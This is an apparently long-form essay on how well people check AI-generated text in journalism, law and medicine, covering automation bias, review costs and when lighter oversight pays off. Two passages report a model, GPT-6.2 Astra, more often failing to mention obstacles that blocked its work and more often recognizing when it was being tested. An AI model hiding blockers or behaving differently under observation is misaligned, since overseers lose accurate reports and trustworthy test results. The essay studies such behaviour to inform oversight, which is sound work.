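It isn't clear whether experience helps reviewers catch errors. The loss of effort in Dell'Acqua's experiment came mainly from the more experienced recruiters. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the opposite pattern in a study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were always right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when the suggestion was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, it fell from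 82.3% to 45.5%.

### The prevalence effect

In most of these experiments, the AI was wrong far more often than a good text generator is today. Rarer errors may be harder to catch. In visual search tasks, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

*Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) showed that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Participants looked for tools in cluttered images, a task modeled on airport baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues concluded from follow-up experiments, published in 2007, that people had become less willing to report a target, not worse at seeing one.

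The effect also occurs in professional work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found that radiologists missed 12% of cancers in a test where half the mammograms showed one. They missed 30% when the researchers inserted the same cases into ordinary screening, where cancer is rare.

The closest evidence for text comes from email. In *Hacking the Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) gave people 300 emails to process in a simulated office job, and made 1%, 5% or 20% of them attacks. People were significantly more likely to fall for an attack when only 1% of the emails were malicious. Spotting a suspicious email is a different task from comparing a draft with its source, which these experiments didn't test.

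In visual search, people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and they decide for themselves when they have looked long enough. An editor who compares every quote with the recording has a fixed list to check, so the effect may be weak as long as she finishes the list. It is more likely to matter for an editor who reads a draft through and stops only where something looks wrong. If it does apply to such reading, reviewers would miss a larger share of the remaining errors as tools improve and errors become rarer.

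*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial with more realistic error rates. Pathologists examined images with and without AI. The AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted observations, or 2.3%. In 12 observations, the pathologist's result met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. This is encouragingly few, but the trial didn't compare rare errors with common ones, so it can't show how much rarity affects whether reviewers catch them.

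### Wrong statements and missing ones

Some wrong statements are obvious to anyone who opens the source. In an example from *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, an AI summary described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as "severe" when the record said "moderate".

People can also misjudge a source they have been shown. Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians whether the sources shown with each AI answer supported it. In 48 decisions, the physician had been right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought no source supported the AI's answer (92%), but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did (34.8%).

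A link to a source is therefore not enough to protect a reader from a wrong answer, and may even make that answer more convincing. But the numbers are small, and the researchers didn't randomly assign which answers had supporting sources. Physicians who already doubted their own answer may have been more inclined both to see support for the AI's answer and to switch to it.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a study of 36 people overseeing an AI agent that wrote computer code. Participants were often highly confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure. Many ran generic checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, and some saw evidence of it but misread it. An editor makes a similar mistake by rereading a draft for sense instead of opening its sources, as happened during the five editorial rounds on Steven Rosenbaum's book.

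Omissions leave reviewers no statement to look up, and they matter more as fabrication declines. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* cites a 2026 test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 100 clinical summaries. Two contained fabrications and 25 had omissions.

*For the record* argues that omissions are particularly hard for people to spot. But in the study of AI-drafted messages, physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. They may have relied on their own medical knowledge, which can help them notice a missing warning as easily as a wrong dose. An editor summarizing an unfamiliar report doesn't have such knowledge.

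Journalists may not think to look for some omissions. The media professionals Yu and colleagues interviewed worried that personalized news would narrow what readers see, but when their own AI tools left out sources, they mostly treated it as a technical fault that better prompts or models would fix.

### Ways to raise the catch rate

Some of the clearest evidence for helping reviewers catch errors comes from combining rewards with feedback. In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, some participants earned 20 cents and a chance in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned right after each puzzle whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% among those without rewards or feedback. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. The experiment can't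 show whether the money or the feedback made the difference, and even with both, people accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

Giving reviewers more time may not be enough for them to catch errors. Shaw and Nave gave some people 30 seconds per puzzle and others no limit. Those with the limit solved fewer puzzles, but both groups followed the chatbot's wrong advice at about the same rate (72.3% with the limit and 74.6% without it), so people with unlimited time evidently didn't use it to check the advice.

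A newsroom can rarely tell an editor on the spot whether she was right to approve a text. Planting test errors in drafts would make this possible. In the 2007 visual search experiments, short practice periods with many targets and full feedback helped people keep finding targets later, when they were rare. Those experiments used images. In any kind of review, planted errors also let an organization measure its catch rate. An editor who finds 15 of 20 planted errors has a measured rate of 75%, but with so few errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. The organization also has to remove every planted error before publication.

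Reviewers could also form their own view before they see the AI's. Buçinca and colleagues (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021) tested interfaces that made people stop and think, for instance by requiring a decision before showing the AI's suggestion. In their study, 199 people chose ingredients for healthier meals, and those who used these interfaces accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who just saw the suggestion with an explanation. But the effect may not carry over to expert work. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a 2014 controlled trial in which similar strategies failed to reduce bias in medical diagnosis.

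In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion for clinicians. According to *AI Consilium*, clinicians diagnosed better in both cases than with conventional resources. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations from the AI don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer more to outputs that are harder to verify, so they may check those outputs less.

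For summaries, the equivalent of deciding first would be to read the source and list its main facts before opening the draft. Fox and colleagues tested this procedure on AI checkers instead of people, giving them transcripts of medical consultations and notes with a fact removed. When the checkers could compare a faulty note with its correct version, they identified the faulty one in 79–94% of pairs if it contained an added or altered statement, but in only 50–63% if it contained an omission (chance is 50%).

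An AI checker performed better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two versions flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the complete notes. That detection rate is useful for an extra check but far too low to replace a reviewer. Both versions did poorly when the missing fact was restated elsewhere in the note. Fox works for Composo, which runs AI checkers of this kind, though the finding doesn't favor the company.

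A second reviewer helps most when they miss different errors from the first. If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors independently, 9% get past both. If they miss the same ones, 30% still get through. Two editors who skim for style will probably miss many of the same errors, whereas one who edits the prose and another who opens the sources should miss fewer of the same ones. Adding a second reviewer can also make review worse if the first relies on the second, as when the lawyers each assumed that someone else had looked up the cases.

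Software can reliably check whether a cited source exists. Yin calls nonexistent references the most detectable form of the problem and says reliable ways to detect real sources cited for claims they don't make are still being developed. A citation check could do harm if a reviewer takes a pass as proof that the source supports the text.

None of these experiments tested editors checking AI-written news or lawyers checking AI-written briefs. So far, newsrooms have mostly described the workload. Sannuta Raghu of Scroll told the Reuters Institute that staff now have to take a "fine-tooth comb" to text they would otherwise have been comfortable publishing, and that this is causing fatigue. She gave no figures for how many errors tired reviewers miss. Court rulings show that lawyers skip checks, but not how often lawyers who do check miss errors.

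It is unclear how well the medical results apply to either profession. A doctor assessing a diagnosis has to weigh evidence, while an editor can check whether a quote is genuine by playing the recording. The experiments are more useful for predicting whether an editor will bother to play it when the draft already looks right.

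## Does checking cost less than doing the work?

Delegation may not be worthwhile even if a reviewer catches every error, because generating, checking and repairing a text can take longer than writing it by hand.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives an example of two analysts who use AI to draft a one-page brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against the companies' filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six minutes without checking it. The second analyst seems to have saved more time, but someone else will have to deal with the two wrong figures.

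### Short summaries at a Norwegian newspaper

At *Bergens Tidende*, a regional daily in Norway, reporters publish 15 to 20 stories of their own a day, and AI writes a short version of each finished story. Jan Stian Vold, the paper's development editor, estimates that a reporter takes three to five minutes to write a short version, but a few seconds to two minutes to check the AI's. An editor then spends another minute or two on it. Vold gave these figures to Trattner (2026) for *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*.

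If an editor would also read a summary written by a person, AI saves one to five minutes per story, or at most about 100 minutes a day across the newsroom. If the editor reads the summary only because AI wrote it, checking can take longer than writing, since the slowest check takes four minutes in total and the fastest summary takes three minutes to write.

Nobody timed this work, and the newspaper helps fund Trattner's research center. But his explanation for the saving is convincing. The reporter has just written the story, so she already knows what the summary should contain. Vold thinks that about one summary in ten needs a fix, usually because the grammar is clumsy or the main point is missing.

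Checking work is harder for people who didn't do it themselves. In a survey by the software company Workday, cited by Trattner, employees at large companies said they lost nearly 40% of the time they saved with AI to rework. American employees in another survey said that each piece of "workslop", AI work that looks finished but isn't, took nearly two hours to deal with. Both figures are self-reported and concern longer documents, so they aren't directly comparable with Vold's estimates.

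Software can do some of the checking. At *VG*, Norway's largest newspaper, AI suggests headlines and search terms for about 200 new articles a day, and a second model checks them before a journalist does. In October 2026 the second model rejected about one in six attempts across the newsrooms that use the system.

### Experiments that time the whole task

Controlled experiments give firmer figures. The table shows results Lijo collected from studies published between 2023 and 2026, some of which used models that are now old.

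| Task | Time with AI | Quality with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Professional writing | 40% less | Grades 18% higher |
| A short programming task | 56% less | No significant difference |
| Consulting work suited to GPT-4 | 25% less | Scores 30–34% higher |
| A consulting task chosen to be beyond GPT-4 | 18–30% less | 14–25 percentage points more wrong answers |
| Physicians' reasoning about cases | About two minutes more per case | Scores 6.5% higher |
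| Experienced developers' work on open-source software | 19% more | No significant difference in later fixes |

A newer experiment, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), also found gains in speed and quality. Consultants, data analysts and managers earned $1.79 a minute on paid tasks with AI, compared with $0.73 without it, and graders rated their work with AI 18% higher.

These studies are good evidence that AI can save time without lowering quality, even when people do whatever checking they think necessary. But the studies measure time only until people hand in the work, so they don't count the time an editor or a partner then spends on it.

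Doing a task faster can also cause large losses for someone else. On the task beyond GPT-4's abilities, consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes but gave 0.245 more wrong answers per task, so using GPT-4 was worthwhile only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes (11.5 ÷ 0.245). A client who acts on bad advice will usually lose more than that.

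*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a trial by the AI evaluation group METR, found the slowdown among developers. The developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points, which is a good reason to treat estimates like Vold's with caution. In METR's follow-up later in 2025, nine returning developers took 18% less time with AI, though METR warned that selection may have affected the result.

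In OpenAI's GDPval benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), the average task took 404 minutes by hand, and an expert took 109 minutes to assess a result. *GDPval* also calculates how long a task would take if an expert tried the model once, reviewed the draft and did the whole job by hand whenever the draft wasn't better than a human's. By this calculation, working with GPT-4o was slower than never using AI (0.87 times the speed), while working with GPT-5 was faster (1.12 times the speed).

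It is harsh to assume that every losing draft must be redone from scratch, since experts judged many of them usable and newer models produce fewer bad ones. But better drafts would still need the 109 minutes of checking. Lijo calculates that with GPT-5's generation time, a model whose drafts were always acceptable would make this process only about 3.6 times as fast (404 ÷ 113.5). OpenAI announced that frontier models were roughly 100 times as fast as experts, but that figure counts only the time the model takes.

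The estimate of review time is also uncertain, because it comes from graders comparing finished work. Someone who had to sign the document might check it more slowly. The calculation also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, and experts judged roughly 3% of GPT-5's losing drafts to be catastrophic.

### The verification-value paradox

Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) that AI often has negligible net value in legal work. He defines net value as the gain in efficiency minus the cost of verification, according to Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*. He argues that AI models have no reliable connection to the facts and that users can't see how the models reach an answer. Because lawyers have strict duties of honesty, they must verify whatever a model produces. He concludes that greater efficiency brings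 a "correspondingly greater imperative to manually verify".

*Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a Stanford paper, described a similar dilemma for lawyers. They could check every proposition and citation by hand and lose much of the promised efficiency, or rely on tools whose risks they didn't know.

The duty to verify is the strongest part of Yuvaraj's argument, and courts have repeatedly enforced it. His inference from that duty to the time checking takes is weaker. In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), he reasons that the more people trust AI, the more serious its mistakes become and the more important it is to check. But an important check can be quick, as when a reporter compares a quote with a recording. Yuvaraj calls his claim a hypothesis, and only measuring the time spent could confirm it.

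In a hypothetical example from Above the Law, AI does research that would take a lawyer ten hours and returns 25 citations, which take eight hours or more to check. That is plausible, since reading 25 cases at 20 minutes each takes eight hours and 20 minutes. But a careful lawyer working by hand would also read the cases she cites. If her ten hours include that reading, AI still saves her an hour and 40 minutes, provided it found the right cases.

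*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique on the Canadian legal site Slaw, similarly argues that lawyers already verify junior colleagues' memos and expert reports. It also objects that Yuvaraj has no data showing that cases found by AI take longer to verify. It adds that many litigators don't read the cases they rely on, so reviewing AI research properly would take them longer than their old habits but produce a better brief.

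A lawyer who replied in the comments argued that confirming an invented case doesn't exist could take a long time. Citation databases have made this less of a problem. His other objection, that lawyers also have to check what AI left out, is harder to answer. To be confident that a tool hasn't missed a leading case, a lawyer has to search for it herself, which uses up the hour and 40 minutes.

Automated checks can reduce the work. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) concludes that tools could shorten review if they clearly separated easy citations from difficult ones. Yuvaraj doubts that automated checks solve the problem, because they can have the same flaws as the tool they check. That is a good reason not to let them approve citations, but they could still help a lawyer decide which cases need the closest reading.

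Another option is to delegate only the search. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes how New Jersey's public defender office tested AI-generated legal research, found it too unreliable for its work and looked to retrieval instead. A retrieval tool finds existing documents, so the lawyer has no AI-written claims to verify. She still has to read them and may miss a relevant one that the tool didn't find.

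The paradox is therefore most convincing for legal research that has to be complete. It is much weaker for low-stakes tasks, which take little effort to verify, according to Law Journal Newsletters (2026).

### Norwegian newsrooms in the 2025 election

Reisjå and Løvlie (2026), in *The GenAI Catch-22*, followed Norway's four largest online news outlets through the 2025 parliamentary election. Between January and November they held 13 interviews with nine people. Four were managers in charge of AI, each interviewed before and after the election. The other five were journalists who worked on quizzes that show voters which parties they agree with. Reisjå was on leave from NRK, the public broadcaster and one of the four outlets.

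The quizzes were a high-stakes task. Users completed NRK's 2.9 million times, in an election with 3.2 million votes.

| Outlet | What the quiz makers delegated | What they or their managers said about time and checking |
|---|---|---|
| NRK | Translating their own text; finding positions in party programs; condensing a party guide | The lead quiz maker gave up on AI because correcting it took longer than doing the work |
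| TV2 | Finding positions; drafting summaries, which staff rewrote | The quiz took a little less time than before, but had four or five errors |
| *Dagbladet* | Finding positions; drafting summaries; looking for missing topics; placing parties on a scale | The journalist felt he saved time; he compared two AI systems and checked facts where they disagreed |
| *VG* | Suggesting questions; simplifying language | The manager said AI tools made work more efficient |

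NRK's lead quiz maker was the most experienced and used AI the least. An expert can make a quiz by hand faster than a novice can, so AI saves him less time, and he probably notices more errors to fix. The quiz makers at the other three outlets had never made a quiz before. They may have saved some of their time by skipping checks they didn't know they needed.

TV2's quiz maker, a student intern, said she asked follow-up questions when an answer looked wrong, but not consistently when it looked right. One AI-written question used "working capital", a phrase favored by opponents of Norway's wealth tax. A colleague, an economics journalist, did part of the checking and spotted the slant when the intern sent the quiz around for comment. The intern said she would have preferred to do the work by hand if she had had time.

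For a quiz at *Dagbladet*, comparing two systems' answers took less work than checking every answer, but it would miss any mistake both systems made. The journalist's colleagues also checked the quiz, though the journalist didn't know whether they had used AI to do so.

NRK had added more parties and questions because it expected AI to make the work faster. When it didn't, the quiz maker had what he called "an insane amount of work". A newsroom that raises its targets before measuring how much time AI saves can leave staff with less time to check than they had without AI.

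Two other NRK projects produced more material than people could review. A tool for checking politicians' claims in live debates couldn't pick out the three or so claims worth checking from perhaps 300. In a study of 10,000 TikTok videos, staff could neither watch all the videos nor review 10,000 AI fact checks by hand.

Reisjå and Løvlie's interviews show how checking can go wrong, but not how much time AI saved overall, because nobody timed the work.

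### Scroll's limit and Quartz's 50 stories a day

*Dagbladet* has a tool that turns another outlet's story into a draft in seconds. The newspaper's AI manager told Reisjå and Løvlie that some staff had written three such stories in an evening alongside other work. He requires reporters to review the output carefully, so how many stories they can responsibly publish depends on how fast they can check them.

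Scroll limited how much AI-assisted output its staff must review because close checking was tiring them out. The Reuters Institute doesn't give the size of the limit. Such a limit leaves more time for each item. An editor with three hours for review can spend six minutes on each of 30 items, or 15 minutes on each of 12.

Annika Ruoranen, who used to lead responsible AI at the Finnish broadcaster YLE, told the Reuters Institute that the middle managers she had to ask to oversee AI were already "super packed" with daily work. Limiting how much text the AI produces helps them more than telling them again to check carefully.

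Publishing many articles a day can leave little time to check each one. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, reports that one reporter, apparently making heavy use of AI, published at least 52 articles on the business site Quartz on October 8, 2026. Waugh estimates that the reporter produces about 20,000 words a day and describes most of the site's AI-assisted content as rewrites of other sources. An AI detector classified two articles as entirely AI-generated and a third as mostly AI-generated. Hobson (2026), in *Quartz after the obituary*, cautions that detectors can't prove how someone wrote an article and that volume alone reveals little about accuracy.

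Producing 52 articles in an eight-hour day leaves about nine minutes for each, from choosing the story to publishing it. An average article of about 385 words takes less than two minutes to read. If the article rewrites a single 800-word source, reading the source takes another three or four minutes. A fast worker could therefore check the names, figures and quotes against the source and have about four minutes left for the other steps.

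Nine minutes isn't enough time to phone someone, read a long report behind the source article or find out what other outlets reported. A rewrite that matches its source perfectly will repeat any mistakes in it.

A second person could do more, but spending ten minutes on each of 52 articles would take her eight hours and 40 minutes, so one writer working at this pace would need more than one full-time editor. Quartz had two editorial staff left after its sale in 2025, according to Futurism's *The Spanfeller Touch*, though it may have hired since.

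### Who gains the time

Using AI is most likely to save effort, even after checking, when the output is short and the reviewer already knows the material, as with a summary of a reporter's own story. It can also save effort when AI searches documents and the reporter reads the passages it finds, as long as missing one would do little harm. It is least likely to save effort when the text has to be complete, or when the reviewer has to learn the subject before judging the draft.

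AI can save a newsroom time overall while giving its editors more work. Suppose it saves reporters 20 minutes on each of 20 stories a day but adds ten minutes of review per story for their editor. The reporters gain 400 minutes and the editor loses 200, so the newsroom saves 200. Unless the editor gets help or drops other work, she will have to check faster and will miss errors, which will offset some of the saving.

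Chris Quinn, editor of the *Plain Dealer* in Cleveland, wrote in a letter quoted by the Church Times that an AI rewrite specialist turns reporters' material into drafts. Staff check every fact, editors review the drafts and reporters have the final say. Leila Atassi, who runs the project day to day, told the Columbia Journalism Review that reporters produce as many stories as before and have an extra day a week to report in the field. Whether the newsroom saves time overall also depends on the specialist's hours and any extra editing.

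Managers may not notice when saving time for some people creates work for others. The Reuters Institute reports that efficiency was the most common measure of AI's success in the survey of 448 newsrooms by FT Strategies and WAN-IFRA, with 42% reporting time saved. *The Independent*'s chief executive says AI tools have made its editors six times more productive (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Independent says editors using AI newsroom tools are six times more productive*). He means economic productivity, which can't be converted into minutes of writing or checking.

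Employers don't automatically get the time that workers save. In the survey behind *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), the time workers saved with AI had almost no correlation (0.008) with the increase in output they reported. If a newsroom wants to use the saved time for checking, it has to put those hours on the editors' schedule.

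## What falling error rates imply for oversight

When a tool makes fewer errors, reviewers find fewer mistakes in the same amount of text, and they may start to read less carefully. An organization whose tool has improved therefore has to decide whether its old rule for checking output still makes sense.

### Fewer errors per text, but more texts

Suppose a newsroom's tool writes 1,000 summaries and 5% contain an error. The editors catch 80% of these 50 errors, so 10 reach readers. A newer version makes errors in only 0.5% of summaries. Because the editors now expect the summaries to be right, they catch only 40% of the five errors, so three reach readers. Readers are better off even though the editors have become worse at checking. The fall in the catch rate is an assumption, though people do miss more targets in visual searches when targets are rare.

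The newsroom will probably want to publish more with a tool this good. If it publishes 10,000 summaries at the new rates, 30 errors will get through, three times as many as with the old tool. Any one summary is still more likely to be right than before, so the higher total may be acceptable if the extra summaries are useful. It is harder to accept when an error hurts someone other than the reader, such as a person wrongly accused of a crime, because three times as many people are hurt.

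At ten minutes a check, reviewing 1,000 summaries takes about 167 hours. Editors catch one error for every four hours of review with the old tool and one for every 83 hours with the new one. Reviewing all 10,000 summaries would take one person about ten months and catch 20 errors. The editors would probably speed up, which would save money and lower the catch rate further.

### When a task should move to a lighter check

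The earlier cost comparison gives the error rate at which a check stops paying for itself:

break-even error rate = v / (d × (L − r))

Here v is the time a check takes, d the catch rate, L the time lost to an escaped error and r the time a repair takes. With a ten-minute check, a 90% catch rate and a ten-minute repair, the break-even error rate is about 2.3% when an escaped error takes up 500 minutes of staff time, and about 0.02% when it takes up 50,000. If a tool's error rate started at 5% and halved every year, the low-stakes check would stop saving time after a little over a year and the high-stakes check after nearly eight.

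Falling error rates also affect whether to delegate a task at all. The next table uses the numbers from the earlier comparison, including the easy check (takes 10 minutes and catches 90% of errors) and the hard check (takes 50 minutes and catches 50%). Each cell gives the tool's error rates at which that option is cheapest.

| Check and loss | By hand | Delegated, with check | Delegated, no check |
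|---|---|---|---|
| Easy check, L = 500 | Never | Above 2.3% | Below 2.3% |
| Hard check, L = 500 | Above 13.8% | Never | Below 13.8% |
| Easy check, L = 50,000 | Above 20.9% | 0.02% to 20.9% | Below 0.02% |
| Hard check, L = 50,000 | Above 4.0% | 0.2% to 4.0% | Below 0.2% |

For the hard, high-stakes task, a more accurate tool at first gives people more to review, because once the error rate drops below 4%, the organization should stop doing the task by hand and delegate it with full review. An organization that bans a tool only because it is inaccurate should therefore usually replace the ban with full review before trying lighter review. Bans that protect authorship or confidentiality don't depend on the error rate and can stay.

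A rule that treats every task alike, such as AP's requirement that a journalist review all output, wastes more time as tools improve. Reviewing headlines stops being worth the time long before reviewing medical notes does. An organization that sorts tasks into tiers of review can adjust, but only if someone keeps measuring the error rate and moves tasks between tiers.

The thresholds also depend on the catch rate. When the loss is 500 and reviewers catch only 40% of errors, the easy check stops being worthwhile once the error rate falls below 5.1%, instead of 2.3%. This is a reason to drop a poor check on low-stakes work, but to improve it where errors would still do serious harm.

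Newsrooms may also misjudge which work is low-stakes. Media professionals interviewed by Yu and colleagues described or expected automation of overnight news, weather reports and minority-language bulletins. A broadcaster that measures stakes by audience size would stop reviewing these first. But a wrong date for a vaccination clinic harms each listener as much in a minority-language bulletin as in a majority-language one, and minority-language speakers may have fewer other sources to reveal the mistake.

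### Errors that are harder to see

A tool's error rate can fall while the remaining errors become harder to catch. In court filings, false quotes and misdescribed cases may already be replacing invented cases.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether a model behaves as intended. But OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, covers this behavior under "Blocker Deception". Instructions that OpenAI added to its coding agent, Codex, substantially reduce these omissions.

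Suppose a reporter asks a text generator to compare the budgets of 12 towns, and one file won't open. The generator compares the other 11 and doesn't mention the problem. An editor could check every sentence against its source and still miss the gap, though she would find it by counting the towns. The newsroom could also have ordinary software record which files the generator opened, which wouldn't depend on the generator's output.

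Small wording changes are also hard to notice. A production specialist at a German public broadcaster told Yu and colleagues that "they opened their shops again" is neutral, while "they could open their shops again" hints that someone had attacked the owners. An AI rewrite could add "could" without changing any name, date or figure that an editor would check.

Different versions of one article can also leave out different facts. Yu and colleagues compared one model's rewrites for language learners with its rewrites for specialists and found that about a third of the essential facts in either version appeared in only one of them. One interviewee described making ten short versions of an article and checking them "for factual accuracy", but that check wouldn't reveal that the versions left out different facts.

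### Repeated errors and changing models

Reporters at different newsrooms make many of their mistakes independently, so one outlet's error often conflicts with what others publish. A shared model removes some of this protection. Suppose 100 newsrooms each have a 1% chance of misreporting a new law. If their errors are independent, an average of one newsroom gets it wrong, and the others contradict it. If all 100 rely on a model that gives them the same answer, the expected number of errors is still one, but there is a 1% chance that they all get it wrong and nobody contradicts the error.

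Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes, unlike the systems that gave the same wrong range for India's share of merchant sailors. An advantage of repeated errors is that once someone finds one, the developer can correct it for every user and newsrooms can search their archives for it.

A newsroom that has stopped full review also needs a way to notice when a new version is worse at something, as GPT-6.2 Astra was at reporting obstacles. If an unannounced update raises a tool's error rate from 0.5% to 5%, an editor who carefully reads 20 random outputs a day has about a 95% chance of seeing an error within three days. A rise to only 1% could take months to distinguish from chance.

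### Keeping the skill to check

Yu and colleagues warn that adding more human review without preserving expertise could repeat what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the "ironies of automation" in 1983. When a machine does most of a job, people step in only when it fails. As failures become rarer, they get less practice for the cases that need the most skill. An editor who no longer summarizes reports herself may lose her sense of what a good summary includes, which she needs to notice omissions.

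The evidence from newsrooms is still mostly managers' impressions. Ibrahim Shehu, editor-in-chief of the Media Trust Group in Nigeria, told the Reuters Institute that many young people in his newsroom "are not thinking a lot" because everyone wants to use AI to finish quickly. If he is right, the greater danger may be that new journalists never learn the skill, a problem that wouldn't show up in a study of experienced editors.

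A newsroom could guard against this by having staff write one summary in 20 themselves. At an hour each, that would take 50 hours per 1,000 summaries, less than a third of the time needed for full review. If someone also checked the staff-written summaries, the newsroom would learn how often its own staff make errors. Few organizations know this rate, which is necessary for the cost comparison.

### What people do as they come to trust a tool

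The most detailed data on trust come from the use of AI agents, which take actions such as running code and changing files. In early 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for permission before each action by default, but users could turn on automatic approval for all actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used it fewer than 50 times did so in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

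Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic explains that beginners approve each step, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the figures don't show whether experienced users catch a larger share of errors. People who keep using a tool for 750 sessions probably differ from those who give up early, and some may have turned off a default setting they never liked.

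Not every interruption corrects an error. People most often interrupted the agent to provide missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Among businesses that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when a task has many steps. A tiered rule based on how hard the work is to verify would usually call for more attention to complex tasks, though these don't necessarily have higher stakes.

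Interrupting an agent also protects people less when they can't undo its work. Only 0.8% of the actions in the same data appeared irreversible. A programmer can usually restore an old version of a file, whereas a newspaper can't make readers forget a false accusation. Letting a tool run and stepping in later therefore suits drafting better than publishing.

By August 2026, Anthropic had stopped relying on step-by-step approval for most of its subscribers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of permission requests, and describes a mode in which software judges the actions instead. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The 97% approval rate doesn't prove fatigue by itself, since most requests were probably for safe, routine commands.

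An experiment described by the software developer Simon Willison offers better evidence. In it, 1,053 paid testers each worked through a session in which one permission request was for a clearly dangerous command. According to the software blog Hyrax, 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's software blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its rate didn't fall as sessions went on.

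The results favor a product that Anthropic sells, and paid testers may care less about a dangerous command than people whose own files are at risk would. Approving commands also differs from editing prose. Still, the drop from 17% to 5% is what one would expect if a long series of harmless requests makes people less careful. An editor who approves 40 headlines in a shift is in a similar position.

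Users seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Hyrax reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, and infers that they read plans carefully but click through individual requests. Some users probably rejected a plan because they had changed their minds about what they wanted, so the figure doesn't measure how well they catch errors. Still, it suggests that an editor might do better making a few substantial decisions, such as which facts a story must include, than giving a long series of small approvals.

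Greater trust may also increase volume. Anthropic reports that, among business customers who adopted the automated check, those using it completed about 25% more code changes. The most productive teams may have adopted it first, so the check may not have caused the whole increase. The increase is also much smaller than the tenfold growth in the summary example, but if error and catch rates stay constant, 25% more output still means 25% more undetected errors.

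### What could replace full review

Organizations that stop checking every output have several other safeguards to choose from. Most of them miss something that a careful reader could catch.

| Safeguard | What it does well | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Random samples | Reveal large changes in the error rate | Most individual errors |
| Review of patterns | Finds bias and repeated omissions | A single invented quote |
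| Sentence-level source records | Trace a claim to its origin | Missing facts and misread sources |
| Automated citation checks | Find sources that don't exist | Real sources that don't support the claim |
| A way to switch the tool off | Prevents further errors | Errors already published |

A newsroom that randomly samples a tool's normal work after it is finished gives the model fewer signs that it is being checked than a staged test would. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, the results will make it look safer than it is. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was being tested. He expects test results to become more misleading over time.

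James Fletcher of the BBC and Kasper Lindskow of JP/Politikens recommend looking for patterns across many outputs, and the study by Yu and colleagues suggests a way to do this for omissions. They marked two to four essential facts in each article, then had an AI evaluator check every adapted version for them. In a manual review of 103 of its judgments, the evaluator agreed well with people (Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). A journalist could list the essential facts once per story, and software could check a thousand versions for them. The list would have to be good, because the software wouldn't detect the omission of any fact that wasn't on it.

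At Scroll in India, Sannuta Raghu has been introducing the News Atom, which labels each sentence of journalism with its source, attribution and editorial context. The Reuters Institute reports that the IPTC, which sets technical standards for news media, is exploring whether the system could become a data standard. If a source turned out to be false, a newsroom with such records could find every sentence that relied on it.

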